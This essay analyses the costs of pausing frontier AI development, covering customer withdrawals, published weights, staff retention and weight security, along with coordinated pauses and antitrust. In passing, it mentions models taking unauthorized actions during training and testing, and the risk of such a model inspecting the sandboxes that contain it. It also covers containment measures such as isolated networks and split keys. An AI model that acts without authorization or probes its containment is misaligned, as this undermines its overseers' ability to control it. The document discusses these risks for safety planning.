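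When security teams lose a tool, attackers can continue. Organizations that protected power or water systems with Mythos 5 went two weeks without it in June. Less capable models could still find many ordinary flaws, as Anthropic's own tests showed, but the strongest model is most valuable for finding the flaws that others miss.

One way to limit this harm is to keep the model running for a short list of vetted customers, as the government did from June 26. A hospital or a water company can probably keep using the model safely if the developer's worry is misuse by criminals. But if the model itself has started taking unauthorized actions, as some did in training and testing during the summer, hospitals and water companies are among the worst places to leave it running, and the developer would have to cut off the customers who would suffer most from losing it.

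Customers with critical uses can prepare for a withdrawal by testing a second model in advance and occasionally running a normal day's work on it. Developers can help by telling them which older model would remain available. Anthropic's original 2023 policy assumed that partners would keep the models they already had during a pause, but that works only if the danger comes from a newer model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

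None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has published, because people run their own copies of it. The developer can't install a better filter on those copies or see how people are using them. Users can also weaken or remove the model's built-in safeguards with some further training.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model, and some posted new copies online. The team had released it under the Apache 2.0 license, whose terms grant users irrevocable permission to copy and share the work. Removing the original download page makes a model somewhat harder to find, but it doesn't affect anyone who already has a copy.

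Published weights also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a closed model. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier models in the series. If people can download an equally capable model, withdrawing the closed one inconveniences its customers but leaves the ability available. Withdrawal does much more good when the closed model is much more capable than any that people can download.

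A developer that wants to publish weights has to do all its safety checks beforehand. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold. Such a test can miss techniques that someone invents later. A more cautious developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months, while it can still switch the model off, and publish the weights only if it finds no serious problems.

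## Keeping staff through a pause

The people who train frontier models can resign at any time, and a rival that hires them gains their knowledge. A developer that hasn't decided what its researchers would do during a pause therefore has one more reason not to pause. But some researchers have left because their company wouldn't slow down, so a developer can also lose staff by continuing.

### The employee-incentives argument

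*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay on LessWrong, focuses on the researchers who make models more capable, whose work a pause would stop. Many have high status and have worked at the company for years, so they could rally other staff against a pause. Their skills and inside knowledge would also speed up any rival that hired them. A company that expects to lose them has a strong incentive never to pause. If it pauses anyway, the companies that carry on grow stronger, and more of them may reach the dangerous level of capability it paused to avoid.

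The essay and the readers who replied to it suggest several remedies:

| Remedy | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, perhaps from an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause | Staff don't learn overnight that their project has stopped | They can use the time to look for another job |
| A "pause role" for every employee, agreed in advance | Few people have nothing to do | The most useful work depends on why the company paused |
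| Paid time off, for years if necessary | Unhappy staff have less reason to join a rival | They can still resign |
| Pay mainly in cash | A pause doesn't reduce anyone's pay | The company needs more cash, and staff have less reason to stay until their shares are theirs |
| Pause commitments between companies | Researchers have fewer places to go | Rivals have to agree |

Readers disagreed about how hard it would be to move staff to safety work. One doubted that a large company could move much of its workforce within weeks unless it had no choice. Another replied that software companies reorganize all the time and that many jobs would hardly change, since the people who keep servers running don't much care what the servers are used for. This reader thought only a fairly small number of researchers would need new projects, and that good ones probably have safety ideas already. A third thought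 a company could absorb its other researchers into safety work only if it already did a lot of it.

The most pessimistic reply was that paying researchers to stay idle would delay rivals only until new people learned the same skills or AI could replace the researchers. That is a good objection to relying on paid leave for a pause of several years, but it is much weaker for a pause of six weeks, because nobody can train a replacement workforce in that time.

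The essay assumed that developers had almost no plans for a pause, though its author admitted knowing very little about how they worked internally. One reader pointed to Anthropic's 2023 promise to plan for a pause, but the promise didn't cover how the company would reassign its researchers.

### Shares and rival offers

Developers pay researchers partly in shares, which typically vest (become the employee's own) in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up their unvested shares. At a private company, employees usually can't sell even vested shares until the company arranges a sale. OpenAI arranged one in October 2025, in which current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* shows that the company had thought about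 how staff would sell theirs.

Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, but a weaker one if a pause lowers the share price. Employees keep their vested shares if they leave, so they bear the same loss on those shares whether they go or stay, though a large holding gives them some reason not to help a rival.

Suppose a researcher earns a $400,000 salary and receives $500,000 of shares a year. The salary is near the top of the $320,000 to $405,000 range that Anthropic was advertising for staff software engineers in August (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). A rival offers the same total, and a long pause then halves the employer's share price.

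| | Before the pause | After the share price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Shares vesting that year | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $650,000 |
| Rival's offer | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Gain from leaving | None | $250,000 |

The developer could close the gap with a cash bonus. For 500 researchers, that would cost $125 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers over 12 months. Keeping ordinary researchers therefore costs little compared with paying for idle computers. A short pause may not lower the share price, either. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its November delay.

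A few people would cost far more to keep. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few senior hires could expect such sums, and not as a simple signing bonus. Matching $100 million for 20 people would cost $2 billion, about what Anthropic owes its suppliers every ten days. OpenAI responded to the competition in August 2025 with special awards for roughly 1,000 employees. News reports put the awards at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each.

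Some employees turn down higher offers. Amodei said that summer that many Anthropic employees had rejected offers from Meta. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 talent report that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff over two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Anthropic had made the most prominent promise to pause of any company at the time, and this evidently didn't drive most staff away. But the company was also growing very quickly, which gave staff a financial reason to stay, and the promise was still untested.

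Departures from OpenAI in early 2026 are closer to what a long pause might cause. TechBriefly (2026) reported that as the company concentrated on ChatGPT, it refused or reduced resource requests from researchers on other projects and closed several of them. Some senior staff left for rivals. A pause would also take resources away from capability researchers, though they could expect to get those resources back.

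AI developers in California can't use contracts to stop staff from leaving for rivals. State law voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and since January 2024 this has covered agreements signed in other states. A company can still sue over stolen secrets, as xAI did in August 2025 when it accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. But researchers who leave without any files still remember which experiments failed. British law gives employers more power. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to non-compete terms of up to a year while continuing to pay them. A California developer can offer paid leave, but researchers are free to end it and join a rival.

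Shares can also influence the people who judge whether a pause is necessary. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes removing this conflict of interest by paying them entirely in cash. The strongest objection it considers is that a warning from an honest evaluator is more convincing if they own shares, because they lose money by giving it. But this benefit depends on the evaluator giving the warning, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt suggests that a company shouldn't count on that.

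Anthropic also tries to hire people who would accept the loss, and reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy. The answers are weak evidence because some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching and can learn what to say. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite such practices to show they fit in.

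### The revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. More than 700 employees eventually signed, out of about 770 by The Information's count. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

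Staff can overrule a board when nearly all of them act together and another company has jobs and computers ready for them. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but if they had persisted, they might have lost almost the entire staff. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The essay treats a similar backlash against a sudden pause as plausible. But the revolt didn't test how staff would react to a pause, because no training run stopped and the board didn't ask anyone to give up work for safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees were trying to keep their leader. In 2026, by contrast, the leaders supported the pauses. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to stop training, according to Axios' *AI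 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are a better guide to what might happen if a board ordered a pause that its chief executive opposed. Employees who sided with the chief executive could make the order very hard to enforce. Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. The company's share prospectus describes Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the founders and carries votes on limited matters. Since employees can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, their votes might decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust over a pause.

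### Losing people by carrying on

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month.

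Anthropic now faces the same problem. Its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10 percent within a decade and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on AI that builds stronger AI by itself.

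David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October 8, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

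Whether staff who would support a pause should leave depends partly on how much influence they have inside the company. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, argued that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier company under present conditions. He said, in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that when one person or company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. But departures can also reduce support for a pause among those who remain. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would support a costly pause, and half of those 300 resign. Support among the remaining 850 falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent. The company then has fewer researchers who would object to continuing, and those who might leave over a pause make up a larger share of the total.

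Many worried employees have stayed and asked for a slower pace. Nolan reported that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in the summer. They wanted the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei and several other founders signed it.

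The letter suggests that many employees would accept a coordinated slowdown. It is weaker evidence that they would accept one at their own company alone, because the signatories asked for a shared mechanism and gave up little by signing. They also didn't threaten to resign, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so most of the four companies' staff evidently didn't sign.

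### New work during the 2026 pauses

Alongside its November delay, Anthropic made the kind of reassignment the essay recommends, moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from the same teams in the preceding months "for the indefinite future", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Staff from these teams are the essay's main concern, whereas the engineers Anthropic began reassigning in April came from product teams.

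A hundred people are about 2 percent of Anthropic's workforce but must be a much larger share of the teams that train its models. Moving them also makes the delay more credible, because researchers who have started new projects take longer to move back than chips, which a company can return to a training run within hours.

Other staff could continue much of their usual work, because Anthropic didn't pause smaller-scale research and development. Amodei expects this research to make up some of the delay, "but far from all". Continuing it probably helps keep capability researchers content, but it also makes the pause less complete.

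Some staff already know what they would do with more time. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who helped review its safety policy, listed projects including better tools for understanding models, stronger outside auditing and detailed investigations of AI incidents. A company could collect such ideas before a pause and work out which ones its capability researchers have the skills to do.

OpenAI's account of its summer halt covers computers and security in detail but doesn't mention reassigning staff. Researchers who switched to safety and alignment work could have restarted sooner, because that work had priority on the new secure systems. Around the same time, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that this puts risk analysts beside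 the engineers who build the systems, where their warnings may have more effect. But reassigning staff during a slowdown can also weaken safety work if it leaves nobody outside the engineering groups responsible for objecting.

The 2026 pauses were too short to show whether researchers would leave during a long one. Two weeks is barely enough time to arrange a job interview, and staff knew that their companies intended to resume. Later resignations would also be hard to interpret, since people had other reasons to leave, including rival offers and fears about safety. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) mentions departures among OpenAI's leaders in August but doesn't attribute them to the pause.

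A company could measure how a pause affects departures by comparing researchers whose projects stopped with similar colleagues whose projects continued. If 5 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second left within six months, the pause might explain the difference. With only 100 people in each group, however, the difference would be two departures, which could easily be chance.

### When AI does more of the research

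*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, counting only agents that staff were using interactively. People had become the bottleneck because they couldn't keep up with what the agents produced. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read all of it.

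Experienced researchers may be becoming more valuable to rivals, at least for now. Anthropic's managers increasingly look for judgment and the ability to work independently, and junior staff make up a smaller share of the company's technical hires. If other developers do the same, fewer people will gain the experience needed to replace a senior researcher who leaves during a pause.

A pause in internal deployment would affect researchers more than it once would have. A researcher who directs several agents loses much of that help if the company stops using its strongest models, as OpenAI did in September. Older models could do part of the work, but a rival could offer the researcher a job with better tools.

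If AI systems eventually do most of the research without close direction, a developer will lose less when a researcher leaves, and fear of departures will be a weaker reason not to pause. Rivals will also have less need to hire people to catch up. But employees who want their company to stop will have less power, because a threat to resign works only if the company can't easily continue without them.

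## Protecting the stored model from theft

When a developer pauses work on a model, the model's checkpoints stay in storage. A thief who copies one has no reason to respect the pause, and can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring or train it further. The checkpoint's weights alone are enough for either purpose.

A more dangerous model needs better protection, which adds to the cost of a pause. Developers already face this cost with models they hold back. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. This uncertainty makes it harder to judge how much protection the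 weights need.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk to include risk from storing a model. Anthropic (2026) recommended a similar definition in the framework it proposed to policymakers in June. Under that framework, any theft of a covered model's weights would be a "critical safety incident", even if nobody had yet used the copy.

### Who might take a copy

Many people in the field describe weight security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report sorts attackers into five classes and defines five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop one class and all weaker ones. It identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

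| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
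| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 matters especially for a paused model. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote that early transformative AI would probably need protection against "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks". A reader objected that this was roughly SL4, and that states would make stealing such a model a top priority. A pause can likewise lead states to prioritize stealing the model. When OpenAI announced that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for hacking, it also gave foreign intelligence agencies a reason to want the weights.

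Attackers also improve while a model sits in storage. Members of the RAND team warned in a piece for the think tank IFP that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. Security that is good enough at the start of a year-long pause may therefore be too weak by the end.

### What the developers say about their security

The leading developers publish security aims and standards, but none publishes a RAND security level that outsiders have confirmed it meets. They have a legitimate reason to keep details private, because a full account of their defenses would help attackers. Anthropic removes some details from its public Frontier Safety Roadmap for this reason, but shares the full version with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees.

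Anthropic has used its ASL-3 protections since May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists preventing the theft of model weights as one of the protections' two aims. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic says it wants to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The ASL-3 security standard, as Anthropic defined it in 2024 and 2025, didn't cover state programs that specifically targeted the company.

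Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 once models can automate AI research or stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally, but it does promise to complete experimental security projects. Its roadmap also sets a target of July 1, 2027 for most of a long list of improvements to its internal defenses.

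OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires a set of security controls for any model rated High, whether or not the company releases it, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses the RAND scale and recommends about SL2 for models that could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It also warns that one company's security does much less good if the rest of the industry doesn't match it.

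None of these standards is specific to a paused model, and some of the reasoning behind them doesn't apply to one. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers in 2025, one reason it gave was that large numbers of people were more likely to get around a released model's safeguards than to use stolen weights. If the public can't access a paused model, the main remaining dangers are theft and misuse by insiders.

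### Copies, hosts and keys

A developer has to find every copy of the model's weights before it can secure them all. During training, copies may be on the training cluster, on testing systems and in backups. Researchers' laptops have sometimes held weights too, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, though companies increasingly keep them inside data centers.

If a developer keeps only one copy of the model, a fire or a failed disk could destroy it, but each extra copy is another target for thieves. Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. A paused developer could keep two encrypted copies in separate data centers and delete the rest. It must also decide which checkpoints to keep, because one saved a few days before the pause may be almost as dangerous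 if stolen as the last one.

Relying on cloud companies makes stored weights harder to protect. Anthropic rents nearly all its computers, so its weights are mostly in buildings that other companies own. Amazon cut off customers' access to Fable 5 in June, but revoking access doesn't delete the files. A developer would need its hosts to confirm what they had done with every copy, including backups. A partner's staff and the companies it works with can also be a weak point. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model.

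Encryption can reduce the need to trust a host, because the host can't read the file if only the developer has the key. The protection is weaker when someone runs the model, because ordinary chips have to work on decrypted weights. Confidential computing aims to protect data during use as well. In February, Anthropic listed a possible project to study whether it could use this method throughout a model's development, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier roadmap goals. Owning a data center removes the outside host but makes the developer responsible for guards and locks. In October, as it prepared to build its own, Anthropic added a goal for physical security.

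The developer must then decide who can open the file. In August, Anthropic reported that it had cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Limits can be much tighter during a pause, because few people need the model every day. The developer can also split the key, using a method known since 1979, so that, for example, any three of five parts open the file but any two reveal nothing about the key.

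Splitting the key could also make a promise to pause more credible. If management held two of the five parts and the board, the Trust and an outside evaluator held one each, management couldn't resume the run without at least one of the other holders. This would work only if no other usable copy of the model existed, and it wouldn't prevent management from training a new one. But it would stop a few executives from quietly restarting the old run under commercial pressure. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive once AI can automate research, though they concern misuse of models rather than pauses.

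### Studying a model without exposing it

A stored model is safest when nobody can run it, but locking it away stops researchers from finding out what went wrong. They may need to reproduce the model's bad behavior under different conditions or examine its internal activity. If resuming requires better evidence of alignment, a complete lock could make the pause permanent.

A running model is more exposed than a stored one. Its weights have to be on working chips, people and programs need ways to reach it, and the model might take unauthorized actions itself. People can also misuse it without stealing anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors gained access to Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access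 within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, so controls on copying them would not have prevented this misuse.

One compromise is to run the model on an isolated network, where a small team can send in approved experiments and take out only the results. Anthropic has built small prototypes of this setup to measure how much it slows people down. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", although it had done little work on the physical security to go with them.

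Isolation suits a paused model better than one that thousands of employees use every day, because it slows fewer people down. It could still lengthen the pause. If researchers in the isolated environment worked at 60 percent of their usual speed, a ten-week investigation would take almost 17 weeks.

Researchers can sometimes avoid using the dangerous model by studying a weaker one with the same fault. Anthropic took a similar approach when it trained a model on 80 faulty environments to study the summer's misbehavior. A weaker model is safer to store and share, but it may not reproduce problems that appear only in more capable models. To study those, the developer may need limited use of the original. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had restricted employees' use of one frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened its controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces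 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

A locked model also can't help defend the company. Anthropic uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and the strongest model may find flaws that the others miss. If the worry is misuse by outsiders, a few security staff could reasonably keep using it for this. Doing so is much riskier if the model has been acting without authorization, because it would be inspecting the systems that contain it.

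### When to delete

Deleting a copy is the only way to permanently eliminate the risk that it will be stolen. But deletion also prevents the developer from resuming the run, and it destroys evidence that researchers, regulators or courts may need. Deletion is easiest to justify when the developer has abandoned a model and finished studying it. Even then, the developer can show that it deleted every copy it knew about, but can't easily prove that no others exist.

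Two of Anthropic's promises are in tension. Under its original 2023 policy, senior staff would consider deleting a model that passed a danger threshold before protections were ready. In November 2025, the company pledged to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. That pledge might not cover a model paused partway through training, but it would cover one that employees had used widely. The company could keep both promises only by storing such models very securely for decades.

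Knowledge of how to train a model remains after its weights are deleted. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and that someone can pass on parts of it in a brief conversation. The developer, or a rival that learned its methods, could train a similar model, but that would take chips, data and time. A thief with the finished weights could start using them right away. Deletion is therefore most effective against criminals and small groups that can't afford a large training run.

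### Why Anthropic waited in November

Anthropic's November delay was partly a response to these concerns. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the two main reasons for waiting to train the next models were to strengthen the security of the new model's weights and to improve alignment. He said Anthropic could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its "safety and security progress by January".

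Delaying the start of training protects against theft better than training the model and then holding it back, because there are no weights to steal during the delay. If Anthropic finishes the new defenses before training starts, they will protect the model from its first checkpoint. The delay doesn't protect Anthropic's existing models, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had also tightened internal security to make its models harder to steal.

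Six weeks is a short time for this work. Anthropic made security a company-wide priority in early April and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Most teams didn't meet them until early summer. The roadmap's larger set of improvements isn't due until July 2027, about six months after pretraining is supposed to begin. Anthropic may have put the most important improvements first, but it hasn't published the standard it must reach by January.

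A developer could publish a security standard without revealing its defenses. An auditor could inspect the systems privately and report only whether they met a named level. This requires detailed criteria. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, is an early attempt to write them for the top level. The Associated Press reported that Amodei wants legislation that could block training at certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Under such a law, a developer would have to satisfy an outside party before starting the run.

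### Does weak security make a pause pointless?

Some people argue that if a rival state can steal the model, a pause only helps that state catch up. The worry is serious because a theft could erase the US lead in a day. Amodei estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Our position on open-weights models*, he wrote that his main concern was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the US.

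Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival that works equally fast, and it considers a six-month pause. Its position after six months would be:

| | No theft | The rival steals the model on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses | 3 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| The developer continues | 9 months ahead | Level |

The pause shortens the developer's lead by six months in both columns, and the theft shortens it by nine months in both rows. Weak security therefore doesn't increase the loss from a pause, but it makes that loss matter more, because a developer that expected to stay ahead could end up behind. A company willing to pause only while it leads should want strong security before it pauses.

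The usual reply is that continuing creates a more valuable target. This is most convincing when the thieves can't improve a model themselves, as with criminals or a state with few advanced chips. A pause prevents them from later stealing a stronger model from the developer, which they could do if it continued with the same weak defenses. The reply is less convincing for a state with enough computers and researchers to keep training the stolen model, because that state will have a stronger one even if the developer pauses.

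Even against such a state, continuing helps only if the developer can protect its next model better than its last. Otherwise the state can steal the next model too, and the developer will have paid for its rival's research. Improving security takes engineers' time and sometimes requires shutting down or rebuilding shared systems, which is easier when no large run depends on them. A developer that thinks its security is too weak for a pause to be worthwhile therefore has a strong reason not to train a more powerful model until its security improves.

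## Rivals, lost lead and competition law

When a developer pauses, rivals that keep working gain on it. The developer loses less of its lead if they pause too, but US antitrust law may forbid companies from agreeing to do so.

### Six weeks in a close race

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A developer with a three-month (13-week) lead would lose 46 percent of it by stopping completely for six weeks while its rivals worked at their usual speed. With a six-month lead, it would lose 23 percent. With a one-month lead, it would finish the pause almost two weeks behind.

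Anthropic continued other research during its November delay, so it probably lost less of its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Two or three days is about 3 percent of a three-month lead. On this estimate, the delay barely reduces Anthropic's lead, but it also gives the world little extra time before dangerous models arrive. The delay could still be worthwhile for the security and alignment work it allows.

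Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones could have a larger effect than the pretraining delay, because the wait recurs with each new model. Lifland estimates that if the company kept the promise throughout a period of rapidly accelerating AI research, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

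Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, though it may overstate the limit, because Amodei has said the shorter wait could grow longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

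### Catching up afterwards

Rivals learn what is possible from the leader's products and can learn how to do it from its published research. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". When the leader stops, its rivals have less new work to learn from and may slow down a little. The effect is probably small over six weeks, since they can still study everything the leader has already released.

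A paused developer may also be able to catch up quickly. Chips keep arriving during a pause and researchers keep finding better methods, so the postponed run can be larger and more efficient when it starts. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. In one, a developer that resumes jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the full length of the pause. The post places the real outcome between these extremes without specifying where.

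Both effects fit into a simple formula:

lead lost = (length of pause × rivals' speed during it) − time made up afterwards

Suppose rivals work at 90 percent of their usual speed during a six-week pause, and the developer later makes up two weeks. It loses 5.4 − 2 = 3.4 weeks, or 26 percent of a three-month lead, instead of the 46 percent it would lose if it lost all six weeks. These inputs are guesses, and nobody has published measurements of them from the 2026 pauses.

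There are good reasons to doubt that a developer that paused could catch up completely. A very large training run goes better if the company has recently done a somewhat smaller one. New models also bring in revenue, investment, talent and data, and they speed up the research that produces their successors. A developer that pauses loses part of each of these benefits. AI-assisted research has become much more important at the leading companies, so the loss of research speed is probably larger than it used to be.

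Some people argue against any pause because overhang could make progress afterwards rapid, and therefore more dangerous than steady progress. AI Impacts considers that claim far too strong in general. A restriction on training causes a sudden jump only if it ends suddenly and developers can catch up. In that case the worry is reasonable, because time for safety work is most valuable when models are close to a dangerous level. A developer that fully catches up after a pause keeps its lead, but only by giving back much of the time the pause gained. Raising the limit gradually would avoid the jump but prolong the slowdown.

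### Four ways to stop together

If every leading developer stopped at once, none would lose its lead over the others. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses first, and other developers pause work on similar models after receiving a warning. The companies investigate, add protections, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

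Besides pausing training, developers would hold back similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research so that others couldn't quickly build the same thing. Several companies might then withdraw their best models in the same week. That would be harder on customers than a withdrawal by one company, but easier on the developers, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

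The paper discusses four versions, which differ in what makes the other companies stop:

| Version | Why other developers stop | Effect on the cost of stopping | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | They fear criticism if they carry on | The developer may lose its lead if rivals ignore the pressure | Low |
| Mutual agreement | They have promised one another | Little lead lost if everyone complies, but a company that cheats gains | High |
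| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with an auditor that tests all their models | Little lead lost, and cheating is harder to hide | Lower than for mutual agreement, but uncertain |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | No lead lost to companies under the same law; penalties make carrying on more expensive | Very low |

Public pressure has a poor record of getting AI companies to pause. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. In a survey of 51 experts at the time, which Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But companies had no assurance that their rivals would pause too.

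Under the other three versions, a company that pauses loses less of its lead, but each company stops more often. Suppose four developers each fail one test a year and each failure leads to a six-week pause. A developer that pauses only for its own failures stops for six weeks a year. Under a joint scheme it could stop for as many as 24 weeks, if the pauses didn't overlap and every model counted as similar. At the earlier estimate of $425 million to $607 million for a six-week pause, 24 weeks would cost each company roughly $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion a year. The cost therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "similar" model, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. A narrow definition keeps the cost down but may let another company train a model with the same danger.

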